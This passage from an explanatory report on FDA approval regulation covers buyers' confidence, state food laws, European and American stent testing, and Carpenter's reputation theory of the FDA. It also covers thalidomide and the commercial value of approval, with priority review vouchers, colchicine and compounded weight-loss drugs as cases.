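The model also assumes that the person who chooses the product benefits from its quality. The argument is weaker when a product could harm third parties, because buyers have less reason to pay for other people's safety.

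The model shows that a power to refuse products can raise demand under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold or whether the gain is worth the costs of regulation. Carpenter and colleagues don't count all of those costs, and they leave out fraud and sudden disasters, such as an exploding toaster, so they do not present the model as a complete case for creating an FDA for other products.

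### State food laws

In *Approval Regulation*, a set of slides from 2009, Carpenter called whether people buy more or less of a product after a government begins to regulate its quality the "critical test" of the theory. As with federal inspection, a rise in consumption would suggest that regulation mainly reassures buyers, and a fall would suggest that it mainly restricts supply. For medicines, he could cite only some positive evidence from insurers' decisions about which drugs to cover. He warned that this evidence was observational and that it was too early to draw a conclusion.

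In the late nineteenth century, many American states passed "pure food" laws that required manufacturers to label their products accurately. *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation* (Law, 2003) compared two explanations for these laws. One was that makers of traditional foods wanted to keep out new substitutes, and the other was that the laws met a need among buyers who could no longer judge what they were eating. The paper found the evidence more consistent with the second explanation.

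Advances in chemistry had made adulteration so hard to detect that shoppers could not reliably punish dishonest brands, but state chemists could still find it. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the earlier study's regressions, which compared states over time, linked regulation to higher consumption of the regulated foods. Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, explains that the study used state data on food prices and consumption. States were also more likely to adopt the laws where measures of concerned consumers and of traditional food manufacturing were higher.

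This fits the confidence effect, but it is weak evidence that a veto has this effect. Most of these laws dealt with labels, and the states did not make firms prove the quality of each food before selling it. Carpenter and colleagues concede this difference, though they note that laboratory tests were an important part of enforcement in many states. The laws also may not have caused the extra demand. Rapid city growth could have led a state to pass a food law and its residents to buy more manufactured food, since city households depended more on food from strangers.

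Some food laws of the period had little to do with buyers' doubts. Dairy producers wanted to limit the sale of margarine, and in 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged each manufacturer $600 a year. Such a tax raises a product's price without giving buyers information about its quality. Law attributes the margarine restrictions to the dairy industry but sees the general labelling laws as an attempt to inform buyers.

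Occupational licences may also work partly by informing buyers. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Law and Marks, which found that licensing could help minority workers enter occupations where customers had trouble judging ability. A licence gave customers direct evidence of skill, so they had less reason to rely on prejudice.

### Stents in Europe and the United States

Medical devices provide a closer test, because for many years the United States required much more evidence than Europe did. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines coronary stents, small mesh tubes that doctors place in narrowed heart arteries. It uses monthly data from 2004 to 2013 on prices and purchases at 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

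In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certified stents for safety and basic performance. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, which usually meant a large randomised trial. Makers had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents entering the American market, but for only 20% of those entering the European market. Where trials had been published, they typically included a total of 1,313 patients before American entry and 280 before European entry. As the model of the veto predicts, many firms did much less testing, or at least published much less of it, when the law didn't require it.

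The most useful comparison is within Europe. Every stent in the sample that the FDA eventually approved was sold there first, often while its American trials were still running. Grennan and Town compared these stents with others sold in Europe whose makers were not running American trials. Both groups could already be sold legally in Europe, so the American trials could affect their use there only through what doctors learned or believed.

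The stents in American trials became much more popular over their first two years in Europe. Their typical use, relative to the number of patients whom doctors examined but didn't give a stent, rose to about 2.7 times its starting level, compared with about 1.6 times for other stents. Their use also became much less volatile, as one would expect if doctors were learning how well each one worked. Use of the other stents stayed about as volatile as before.

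The raw difference between the two groups' growth is 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.34, so chance could plausibly explain it. Grennan and Town strengthened the case for learning by checking several other explanations. If makers had simply promoted these stents harder over time, use in the United States should also have climbed after launch, but it stayed flat. The researchers also found no sign of similar learning for angioplasty balloons, a related device that faced similar requirements in both regions. More information could also reduce demand. European sales of a stent called CoStar collapsed when its final trial showed that it was less effective than existing stents.

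Grennan and Town found no jump in European demand when the FDA approved a stent or when its trial ended. Doctors seem to have responded gradually to trial results, which researchers presented at conferences and in journals, rather than to the FDA's decision. Heart specialists are a small group who follow new devices closely, so they had less need for a regulator to interpret the evidence. General practitioners or patients might depend more on the decision. In this case, though, the FDA raised European demand by requiring trials, and its approval had no measurable effect beyond that.

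Grennan and Town then built a statistical model of how doctors choose stents. In the model, a stent becomes more attractive as its expected quality rises, and less attractive as its price or the uncertainty about its quality rises. They used the model to estimate what would happen if all the stents had the same amount of testing, with prices and the range of products unchanged.

| Testing before sale | Examined patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall from expected benefit, per stent |
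|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements only | 24.0% | $560 |
| European requirements plus 6 months of US-style trials | 26.4% | $429 |
| European requirements plus 18 months | 29.0% | $292 |
| European requirements plus 30 months | 30.3% | $221 |

Grennan and Town estimate that European testing almost doubles the use of stents, and that long American-style trials add about another quarter. The first row is the least certain, because every stent in the data had met at least the European safety requirements. The estimates also indicate that doctors were averse to risk, so they support the confidence effect for cautious buyers but don't test the more surprising claim about risk-neutral ones.

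In exchange for this gain, American doctors had fewer stents to choose from, an average of 11 compared with 39 in Europe. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later. When the researchers accounted for longer trials delaying some products and keeping others out, they found that the combined benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest with 16 or 17 months of trials beyond the European requirements. The benefit was then 4 to 6% higher than under the European requirements alone, and the trial length was close to what the FDA already required.

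This result depends on how uncertain a product's quality is and how much the tests reveal about it. Longer trials would have brought almost no benefit if the stents' quality had been half as uncertain to begin with, or if each month of trials had yielded only a fifth as much information. A strict regulator that relies on uninformative tests would therefore delay products without creating much confidence in them.

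Records of how patients fare in ordinary care could provide information that a veto would otherwise have to produce. Doctors learned almost nothing about stents from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded how patients with each type fared. Grennan and Town estimate that if such records could teach doctors as much as trials did, at no extra cost, no trials beyond the European ones would be needed. The total benefit would then be up to 18% higher than with pre-market testing alone. This is optimistic, because patients in ordinary care are not randomly assigned to treatments, which makes it harder to tell whether a device caused an outcome.

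Older research on medicines was less favourable. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness had greatly reduced the flow of new drugs and left the public worse off. Another economist, Peter Temin, replied that much of the decline had begun before 1962. Law reports that later work nevertheless supports the view that FDA approval has reduced the availability of new medicines. Carpenter and colleagues object that such studies overlook the benefits of confidence when they count only gains in safety. Physicians may prescribe approved drugs more readily while patients lose others that arrive late or never, and the balance between these effects may differ between stents and medicines.

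### When buyers distrust the regulator

The confidence effect depends on both testing and buyers' trust in the results. In the worked example, testing cuts the variance of the better product from 0.0218 to 0.0187, but a buyer who dismisses the results still faces the original variance. That buyer has no reason to switch any sooner, even though the firm has paid for the tests and the regulator has done its work.

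Carpenter and colleagues warn that the public loses vital benefits of approval regulation when buyers think the regulator "is being duped, is colluding with the Firm, or is otherwise negligent". Even a regulator that few people trust can still keep bad products off the market. In 2009, they wrote that the FDA appeared to have lost a good deal of public confidence in recent years. Their model doesn't explain how a regulator earns that confidence, a question they leave to historians. They add that a regulator's many audiences may not all see it the same way.

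## What was the FDA's reputation, and how did physicians and scientists help to build it?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the work on buyers' confidence, also wrote the fullest history of how the FDA earned that confidence, *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010). The book took twelve years and drew on more than 100 archival collections, according to Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*. It treats the agency's reputation as the main source of its power over medicines and also as one of the limits on that power. Carpenter argues that the FDA's influence came partly from the law and partly from what other people believed about the agency, and that its officials worked hard to shape those beliefs.

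### One agency, several audiences

Carpenter defined a reputation as any set of beliefs that an audience holds about a person or organisation, in an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010). The FDA has many audiences, including patients, physicians, companies, Congress and the courts, and it can present itself differently to each. Patients may see it as a protector, while companies see it as a policeman. G. Kirk Raab, who ran the biotechnology company Genentech in the 1980s, liked to compare the agency to a soldier who had once kept him off a Brazilian airstrip at gunpoint. "They own you body and soul," he said of the FDA, according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*.

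Carpenter divides a reputation into four aspects. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* quotes his definitions, which the table puts in simpler words.

| Aspect | What an audience wants to know | Where it mattered for the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Did the agency get it right? | Keeping thalidomide off the market |
| Technical skill | Does it have the knowledge and methods to get it right? | Reviewers trained in pharmacology |
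| Fair procedure | Does it follow the procedures that law and science suggest? | Outside experts' review of older drugs |
| Moral purpose | Does it show compassion, and is it free of improper influence? | Demands from AIDS patients for earlier access |

An agency can do well on one aspect of its reputation and badly on another. A dying patient may accept that the reviewers are competent and still think them heartless for making him wait. In Carpenter's view, moral criticism from cancer and AIDS patients changed the FDA's behaviour far more than economists' complaints about slow approvals did.

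### The power to command, to refuse and to define

Carpenter argues that this reputation supports three kinds of power. The first, directive power, is the ability to order a company to do something, such as change how it makes a drug. These orders could be weak once a drug was on sale. By September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised, according to Carpenter's *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (2006). The FDA could not fine them, and although it could suspend a drug's approval, that would also have punished the patients who took it.

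The same companies responded "quickly and completely" when reviewers asked for more data before approval. This is an example of the FDA's gatekeeping power, which comes from its ability to keep a product off the market. Much of the effect goes unrecorded, because a company may abandon a promising compound after Phase II if it expects the FDA to reject it. According to Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, Merck earned reviewers' trust and relatively quick approvals by dropping many weaker products early and adopting the research methods reviewers favoured.

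Conceptual power is the ability to shape the terms and methods that other people use. The three phases of clinical trials are an example. The 1962 law required "well-controlled investigations" but gave little guidance on what they were. FDA officials took the phrase to mean trials that assigned patients to the drug or a placebo at random, without telling patients or their doctors who was getting which. Companies and universities came to take this definition for granted, and it also spread abroad. Starting in 2015, Chinese officials rewrote their drug rules to match those of the FDA and other regulators, with help from American experts, as a former FDA employee recounts in the magazine Asterisk.

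The rules on patients' consent combined all three kinds of power. The FDA required research institutions to set up review boards, eventually about 5,000 of them, which had to approve each study before it could begin. The agency checked the studies a board had approved but never those it had turned down, so a board risked more by being lenient than by being strict. The FDA could also disqualify a board, and the whole institution would then lose its research money from government and drug companies. This let the FDA influence experiments in thousands of places, even though it had few staff and its inspectors seldom visited.

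### What reviewers already did in the 1950s

The 1938 law let the FDA judge only whether a new drug was safe, but the agency's reviewers reasoned that they couldn't judge safety without knowing what the drug was for. A side effect that is tolerable in a cancer treatment may be unacceptable in a headache pill, and no side effect is acceptable in a drug that does nothing. Melnick writes that by the 1950s, officials were arguing that a drug had to work for its "intended use".

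FDA officials developed their standards with a favoured group of university professors and company researchers. Large controlled studies gradually replaced doctors' testimonials. Officials also extended their control by insisting on approving package inserts and even the brochures that companies sent to doctors, and by requiring a new application, with trials, for a weaker dose of a drug already on sale. Manufacturers protested when field investigators claimed the right to review personnel policies in their factories.

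Carpenter concludes that the 1962 law's effectiveness requirement largely confirmed what reviewers were already doing. If so, scientists inside and around the agency had built the modern system before Congress wrote it into law. But his conclusion probably doesn't hold for every review, because the FDA later had to re-examine thousands of drugs that it had allowed onto the market on evidence of safety alone.

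### Frances Kelsey's refusal

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960 as one of a handful of medical officers. She had a doctorate in pharmacology and a medical degree, both from the University of Chicago, and had reviewed research papers for the American Medical Association (AMA), according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. A month into the job, she received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. A German company had developed the drug, and its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, had applied in September, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

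Kelsey later guessed that her colleagues had given her the file when she was new because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill that Europeans had been taking since 1957. The company wanted approval before the holidays, which she described in University of Chicago Magazine as "apparently the season for sedatives and hypnotics".

Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. The law gave her 60 days to act, but if a reviewer told a company that its application was incomplete, the application counted as withdrawn. The company then had to resubmit it with more data, which restarted the 60 days. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without proving it dangerous, as long as she could show that the company hadn't proved it safe. Richardson-Merrell sent in more material and put constant pressure on her, but she kept asking for reliable evidence. Early in 1961 she read a letter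 in the *British Medical Journal* that reported nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide. This strengthened her doubts, and she asked the company whether the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Late in 1961, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. WETA counts 17 cases in the United States, where some 20,000 people had taken the drug in trials. Kelsey had held the drug back before anyone published that link, so her refusal seemed to show that demanding good evidence could protect people even from a danger nobody had yet identified.

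Most Americans learned of this only in July 1962, when Morton Mintz told Kelsey's story in the *Washington Post*. An aide to Senator Kefauver, whose drug bill was in trouble, had given him the tip. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the drug amendments in October. In *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, Mintz credits the article with making the press and the public much more aware of the need for regulation. He is not a neutral judge of his own work, but the sequence of events supports him.

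Carpenter calls the article a "carefully timed leak", and he finds a similar effort to shape the news in 1937. Newspapers at first presented the elixir deaths as those of Black men in the South who had taken a remedy for venereal disease. The Secretary of Agriculture then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died, expecting her death to move Congress. Reviewers of the book disagree about whether the early coverage was accurate. Melnick writes that Black men were by far the most numerous victims, while Reason calls that account inaccurate because the company sold the elixir nationally and many patients were children.

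Kelsey's success was partly luck, since the application might have gone to a less sceptical reviewer. But Carpenter's research suggests that her superiors hired and supported her because they wanted tough, well-trained pharmacologists. The agency had made it more likely that someone like Kelsey would review a drug like thalidomide. Turning her refusal into a public triumph also required allies in Congress who needed a heroine.

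### Trials, old drugs and the courts

Before 1962, companies could send an experimental drug to any qualified investigator if they labelled it as experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases. The new law and the rules that followed in 1963 put these trials under the FDA's supervision. Kelsey, whom the public associated with sound evidence, became head of the branch that oversaw experimental drugs, and from the late 1960s until the 1990s she led the division that checked investigators' work.

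The FDA did not have the staff to re-examine the older drugs as well, so it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of leading researchers that advises the government. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, the academy organised 180 physicians and researchers into 30 panels. The programme had assessed more than 3,400 drugs when it ended in the early 1980s.

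The panels gave the FDA expertise it lacked. They also made it harder for a company to dismiss an unfavourable finding as the opinion of a few officials, since respected specialists had reached it. Serving on the panels also gave many leading physicians practice in judging drugs by the FDA's standard.

Judges also strengthened the FDA's position. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, Kathleen Boozang points to *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a company president's conviction for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs without requiring proof that he knew about the fault. Thirty years later, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, the Court agreed that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company with no well-controlled studies supporting an older drug. Without that ruling, companies could have kept ineffective drugs on sale for years by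 demanding hearings.

These rulings are weaker evidence for Carpenter's theory than Kelsey's story is. Judges may have deferred to the FDA because Congress had given it broad powers, or because they were reluctant to second-guess any technical agency. The fame of the thalidomide case also cannot explain the 1943 decision, which came almost two decades earlier. Still, the FDA's victories made it look more formidable to companies considering a lawsuit. In a 2007 draft of the book's introduction, Carpenter describes this as a loop: "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power."

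### Physicians on both sides

University pharmacologists were among the FDA's most useful allies. They supplied methods for testing drugs, and many testified to Congress in favour of reform. They also stood to gain from the FDA's demand for controlled trials, which created work for people who knew how to run them and helped make clinical pharmacology, the study of how drugs act in patients, a recognised specialty. A company seeking approval had good reason to hire investigators whom the FDA's reviewers respected.

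Organised medicine was less friendly, in part because it had its own gatekeeper. In 1905 the AMA set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to examine medicines. Simmons (1905), the editor of the association's journal, announced the council in *Letter from Chicago*. He explained that physicians needed a place to check the character and reliability of the products companies promoted to them, and a way to tell honest preparations from "secret nostrums". The council listed the drugs it accepted in a book and gave them a seal. The journal did not accept advertisements for drugs the council judged unsafe. Federal officials, who had no power to review drugs before sale, often relied on the council's findings.

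The seal was weaker than the FDA's later approval because a company could ignore the council and keep selling, although it lost a valuable place to advertise. Some physicians also resented being told what to trust. *Selections and Abstracts*, a column in a rival medical periodical, called it "ridiculous" to make the council's approval the test of a drug's honesty and effectiveness, and doubted that the profession would submit to "any such domination". As the FDA's reviews grew more demanding, the AMA stopped being the leading source of information on drug safety and eventually gave up the seal.

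The AMA opposed many of the FDA's new powers. According to Boozang, it feared they would interfere with physicians' freedom to make decisions, and it also objected to the growing role of pharmacologists who were not medical doctors. Opponents of effectiveness reviews argued that the doctor treating a particular patient should judge whether a drug worked. FDA officials doubted that ordinary practitioners could judge the drugs that companies promoted to them.

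Practising physicians nevertheless gained from the arrangement. A family doctor could not run a trial of a new sedative, and the salesman who recommended it was paid to sell it. The FDA could demand evidence from every manufacturer, including those that would never have volunteered it to the AMA's council. Doctors also kept much of their authority, because patients still needed a prescription for most of the important drugs and doctors still chose among the approved ones. The AMA was defending a freedom that many of its members lacked the information to use well. It is harder to know how many of them saw it that way at the time, since the surviving arguments come mostly from editors, officials and professors.

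### Can capture explain the same facts?

The best-known rival to Carpenter's account is capture theory, which holds that regulated firms come to control the agency that regulates them. The economist George Stigler advised scholars to infer a regulation's real purpose from who benefits from it. Large, established drug companies have tended to get faster approvals than small ones, which looks like evidence that they have captured the FDA.

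Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model to show that this pattern can arise even if no company has any political influence. A regulator reviews a product of unknown danger *μ*, the rate at which it harms people. Approving the product earns the regulator a payoff *A*, which reflects how many patients want it and how well they are organised. But the regulator's reputation suffers in proportion to *μ*. As tests proceed, the harm observed by time *t* is:

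- *X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

Here *z*(*t*) is random noise, and *σ* determines how much the noise obscures the true danger. If the regulator's uncertainty about *μ* starts with a variance of *s*, the variance remaining at time *t* is:

- *S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

The regulator can approve a drug at any moment or wait for more data. It treats approval as final, because recalling a harmful drug would not repair its reputation. Its best policy is to approve once the estimated danger falls to a threshold. This threshold is strict at first and relaxes as uncertainty shrinks, so a drug has to look safer to win approval early than late.

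Familiar firms benefit because the regulator starts out less uncertain about their products. Suppose uncertainty about the product contributes a variance of 1, uncertainty about an unknown firm adds another 1, and *σ*² is 4, with time in months. To reduce the total variance to 0.8, the regulator needs three months of data from the unknown firm but only one month from a firm whose record it knows perfectly. A familiar firm can get faster approval even when its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator knows what to expect.

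Large firms gain a second advantage if they are the first to treat a disease. Patients with no treatment press hardest for one, so the regulator gains more by approving the first drug than a later one, even when the later drug is better.

The model shows that faster approvals for big companies don't prove capture. They don't prove the reputation theory either, since both theories predict them. Carpenter notes that the two mechanisms may also reinforce each other. His historical evidence is more useful for choosing between the theories. If drug companies had controlled the FDA, it is hard to see why they would have fought so many of its new powers. That argument is strongest for the period when the agency was gaining those powers. Carpenter says things have changed since the early 1990s, and that user fees have added to the perception that the FDA serves the industry.

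### What would count against the theory?

Henry Miller, who spent about 15 years at the FDA, found the book superb history in many respects but a poor guide to what motivates regulators. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that officials often serve themselves by seeking bigger budgets and more responsibilities. He also argues that they fear approving a harmful drug much more than delaying a useful one, because a harmful approval can end a career while few people notice a delay.

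The second point is closer to Carpenter's theory than Miller allows, because officials who fear public blame are worried about their reputation. Miller's point about budgets differs more from that theory. Carpenter replies, in effect, that FDA officials usually want authority only when they think they can use it for public health. The review boards don't fully fit either view. The agency greatly extended its reach through them, as Miller would expect, but most of the new staff worked for universities and hospitals.

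In *Regulator Status*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks that people admired the FDA for its scientific prestige, and cared much less whether it struck a good balance between the benefits and costs of regulation. If so, the agency's standing is poor evidence that its decisions were good. Carpenter's account allows for this, because technical skill and results are separate among his four aspects of reputation. In an experiment between 1992 and 1994, the FDA paid an outside organisation, the Mitre Corporation, to review five supplements to drug applications. Miller reports that Mitre agreed with the FDA's own reviewers every time. Five supplements are too few to settle much, but they suggest that outside experts could reach the same verdicts, and that the FDA's standing therefore rests on more than its reviewers' skill.

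The theory is also hard to test because it fits so many outcomes. The economist Tyler Cowen observed in Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* that an agency protecting its reputation may sometimes be too strict and sometimes too loose. To test the theory, a researcher would have to predict, before a decision, which audience the agency feared most and what that audience wanted.

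One such prediction is that officials will be slow to act against drugs they approved themselves. In 1963 the FDA reviewer John Nestor told Congress that colleagues met questions about past decisions with "indifference, disapproval, or even hostility", and the agency's own safety staff made similar complaints four decades later. Carpenter concedes that the link to reputation is "certainly difficult to prove". The link would look doubtful if officials withdrew their own approvals as readily as their predecessors'.

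The FDA's influence abroad may come from the American drug market rather than from the agency's reputation. That market is the world's largest, and when Carpenter was writing it had no explicit price controls, so companies everywhere had to satisfy the FDA to earn the most money. If the FDA's influence on foreign companies shrinks along with the American share of the world market, the market was probably the main cause. If other countries keep copying the FDA's methods anyway, reputation becomes the better explanation.

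The theory has most trouble explaining the years just before the book appeared. Carpenter writes that the FDA's reputation and power had both declined. Polls support him on reputation. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Miller agrees that the FDA's reputation had declined but argues that its power had grown, because Congress had let it dictate the wording of labels, require trials after approval and restrict how companies sold risky drugs. If reputation is the main source of power, Congress should have been less willing to give the agency more power.

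Carpenter could answer that Congress is a different audience from the public, or that legal powers are a poor measure of influence. Either answer would need evidence of what members of Congress thought of the FDA before they voted, since otherwise almost any change in the law could fit the theory. Melnick, who admired the book, also doubted that its approach could explain the decline. He wrote that Carpenter had shown how the FDA kept its standing with many audiences but had said little about how those audiences were changing.

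## What is FDA approval worth to a company?

FDA approval lets a company sell its drug, makes insurers more willing to pay for it, and often brings some years of legal protection from competitors. Approval can also block certain lawsuits, make it easier to enter foreign markets, and persuade doctors and patients that the drug works. Because these benefits arrive together, a company's sales after approval don't show how much each one contributes. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company gained or lost one benefit while most of the others stayed the same.

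Companies must expect FDA approval to be worth a great deal, or they would hardly keep spending so much for a chance at it. Corey and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Pharmaceutical and Biotech Companies, Executives, and Investors as Amici Curiae*, put the average cost of developing a new drug at around $2 billion. They estimated that about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, nearly twice the rate implied by the FDA's figures for the three trial phases. They were lawyers arguing for stable regulation, so they had reason to stress the expense.

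### Share prices before and after a decision

Financial researchers estimate the value of an announcement by comparing the change in a company's share price with the change that movements in the wider market would predict. They call the difference an "abnormal return". *FDA Drug Approvals* (Sturm, Dowling and Röder) used this method and found that investors react quickly when the FDA approves a drug. *Financial Determinants of Market Reactions to FDA Drug Approvals* (Antony, 2025) found significant positive abnormal returns after approvals between 2014 and 2024, though their size varied with the company's finances.

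These gains understate what approval is worth, because investors who expect good news buy the shares in advance. Let *V* be the difference in a company's value between approval and refusal, and *p* the probability of approval that investors assume. Before the decision, the share price already includes *pV*. The decision then changes the company's value as follows:

- rise after approval = (1 − *p*)*V*
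- fall after refusal = *pV*

If approval is worth $1 billion and investors think it 90% likely, the company's market value rises by only $100 million on approval but falls by $900 million on refusal. *Abnormal returns around the announcement of clinical trial study results*, a study from Aalto University in Finland, found that the expected odds of success helped explain why investors react differently to good and bad news, especially at larger companies.

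Even a perfect estimate of *V* would combine the value of permission to sell with the value of everything else that approval brings. The case of Outlook Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, comes closer to separating the two. According to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Corcept and Outlook Filings, Crushing Stock Prices*, Outlook had already won European approval for its drug, sold there as Lytenava, when the FDA rejected its resubmitted application and asked for more evidence that the drug works. Outlook's shares fell, and because it still had permission to sell in Europe, the fall reflected mainly what it had lost in the United States. But investors may also have thought less of the drug after learning that the FDA's reviewers doubted the evidence.

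### The price of four months

Companies also buy and sell faster reviews. Congress lets the FDA award a "priority review voucher" to a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases or rare childhood diseases. The company can sell the voucher or use it to speed up the review of another drug. A voucher shortens a review by up to four months but doesn't change the odds of approval, as 이 (2026) explains in *우선심사 바우처*, a Korean guide to the scheme.

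Recent buyers have paid around $200 million for a voucher. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold one for $200 million in 2025, the highest price in almost a decade, according to BioSpace's *Jazz Sells Priority Review Voucher for $200M*. Fortress Biotech and its subsidiary Cyprium agreed to sell one for $205 million in February 2026, as Salgaller (2026) reports in *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*. Congress renewed the voucher scheme for rare childhood diseases that same month, allowing the FDA to award more, but prices stayed high. BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) reported a sale at $180 million in April. Egetis Therapeutics later agreed to sell a voucher it had received in September. The price was $190 million, or nearly $50 million for each month of review time the voucher saves.

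A voucher shortens the FDA's review by four months but doesn't give anyone more reason to believe the drug works. The company runs the same trials, reviewers apply the same standard, and a patient who takes the drug will probably never know that its maker used a voucher. The four months matter because the company can't sell the drug while it waits. If the drug's patents expire on a fixed date, starting earlier adds four months of protected sales. Sales also reach their peak earlier, so the company in effect gains four more months at the peak. A drug that earns $600 million a year in profit at its peak would therefore earn an extra $200 million, although the company must discount that figure because the money is years away and the FDA may refuse approval.

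Only companies with very promising drugs would pay such prices, so voucher prices reflect the cost of waiting for those drugs, not a typical one. A voucher's value also depends on clear rules about who receives one. In November 2026 the FDA suspended its commissioner's separate voucher scheme after experts had repeatedly questioned how the agency chose the recipients (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*).

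### Colchicine: approval first, a monopoly later

Doctors have used colchicine, a plant compound, to treat gout for centuries. Companies sold it in the United States for decades before 1962 and afterward kept selling unapproved pills that contained only colchicine, according to *Takeda Pharmaceuticals, U.S.A., Inc. v. Burwell* (2015), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In 2006 the FDA began a campaign to remove unapproved drugs from the market. The manufacturer URL Pharma ran a one-week trial with 185 patients, and the FDA approved its version, Colcrys, in the summer of 2009.

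*The Law of Unintended Consequences Rears Its Head* (Cohen, 2010) reports that when the FDA approved URL Pharma's colchicine, the company got exclusive rights to market it for acute gout for three years and for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease, for seven. But older colchicine pills, whose makers had never applied for approval, stayed on sale alongside it for more than a year.

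URL Pharma's FDA-approved colchicine, Colcrys, cost about $5 a pill, while the unapproved version cost 44 cents. Prescriptions for the unapproved pills rose from 1.1 million in the first four months of 2009 to 1.2 million in the same months of 2010, according to MDedge's *Unbranded Colchicine Getting Hard to Find*. This increase suggests that doctors and patients didn't put a high value on approval. URL Pharma sued its competitors, arguing that merely selling colchicine falsely implied FDA approval. A court refused to stop their sales before the case was decided.

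This is only a limited test of belief. Some doctors may not have known that the cheap pills lacked approval, and those who did know had years of experience with colchicine, so they had little doubt for approval to remove. Approval would probably do more for a drug that no doctor has prescribed before.

Insurers treated the two versions differently. Carpenter and Ezell point out that insurance usually pays only for drugs on the insurer's list of covered products, so insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary medicine. In 2010 Medicare's prescription drug plans replaced unapproved colchicine with Colcrys, because the FDA could not vouch for the safety, purity or effectiveness of the older pills. Coverage matters much less at 44 cents a pill than at $5, though. Total prescriptions for the cheap version still rose that spring, perhaps because many patients could afford it without insurance.

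Approval doesn't guarantee that insurers will pay. Medicare, for example, restricted coverage of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after the FDA approved it. But state Medicaid programmes, which cover people on low incomes, must by law pay for nearly all approved drugs from companies that give the government a rebate. The price that Medicaid paid for a colchicine pill rose from $0.24 in 2008 to $4.20 after the approval, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020).

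URL Pharma gained its monopoly in the autumn of 2010, when the FDA gave notice that all other makers of single-ingredient colchicine pills needed approval (Federal Register, 2010). They had 45 days to stop making the unapproved pills and 90 days to stop shipping them, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA orders halt to marketing of unapproved single-ingredient oral colchicine*.

Ly, Giuriato and Song (2023), in *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years*, followed gout patients with insurance through an employer. They found these changes:

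| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a colchicine prescription | $11.25 | $190.49 |
| Patient's share of that price | $7.37 | $39.49 |
| Colchicine pills per patient per year | 35.0 | 27.3 |

URL Pharma already charged about $5 a pill before the order. The average price jumped because buyers lost the cheap alternative, so the company gained mainly by selling more pills at a price few had been willing to pay. If prescriptions stayed about the same size, spending on colchicine per patient rose roughly thirteenfold, even though patients took fewer pills.

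Colchicine's higher price reduced its use by more than any added confidence from the new trial increased it. After adjusting for patients' age, health and other characteristics, Ly and colleagues estimated that use fell by 17% in the first year and 27% by 2019. Emergency visits for gout rose by about 40% over the same period. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in medical care may explain part of these trends. Still, the FDA's chief drug official, Janet Woodcock, wrote that the research behind Colcrys had produced important new information on how to use colchicine safely.

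Takeda, which later owned Colcrys, sued to protect its position after the FDA approved a competing colchicine capsule, Mitigare, in 2014. It asked a judge to suspend or cancel that approval, arguing that the rival company should have addressed the Colcrys patents in its application. Takeda lost in January 2015. Its own approval was never in danger, but it was worth less once a competitor had approval too.

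### Copies of the weight-loss drugs

Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly had approval, patents and famous brands for their weight-loss injections, but still lost many customers to unapproved copies. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Wegovy, and Lilly sells tirzepatide as Zepbound. Both are often called GLP-1 drugs, after the hormone they imitate. Pharmacists can mix, or "compound", a drug for an individual patient without FDA approval. They have more freedom to copy an approved drug while the FDA lists it as in short supply, as it did with both of these drugs.

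The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, but compounded copies of both drugs stayed on the market. Novo Nordisk estimated that a million people took a compounded GLP-1 drug in 2025 and called compounding a barrier to its growth, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*.

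The two companies sued to stop the trade and also looked to the FDA for help. Their lawsuits had mixed results, according to McDermott's *FDA puts compounded weight loss drug advertising in its crosshairs*. In October 2024 Novo Nordisk asked the agency to put semaglutide on a list of drugs too difficult to compound safely. The FDA stayed largely quiet until September 2025, when it sent more than 40 warning letters about misleading advertising.

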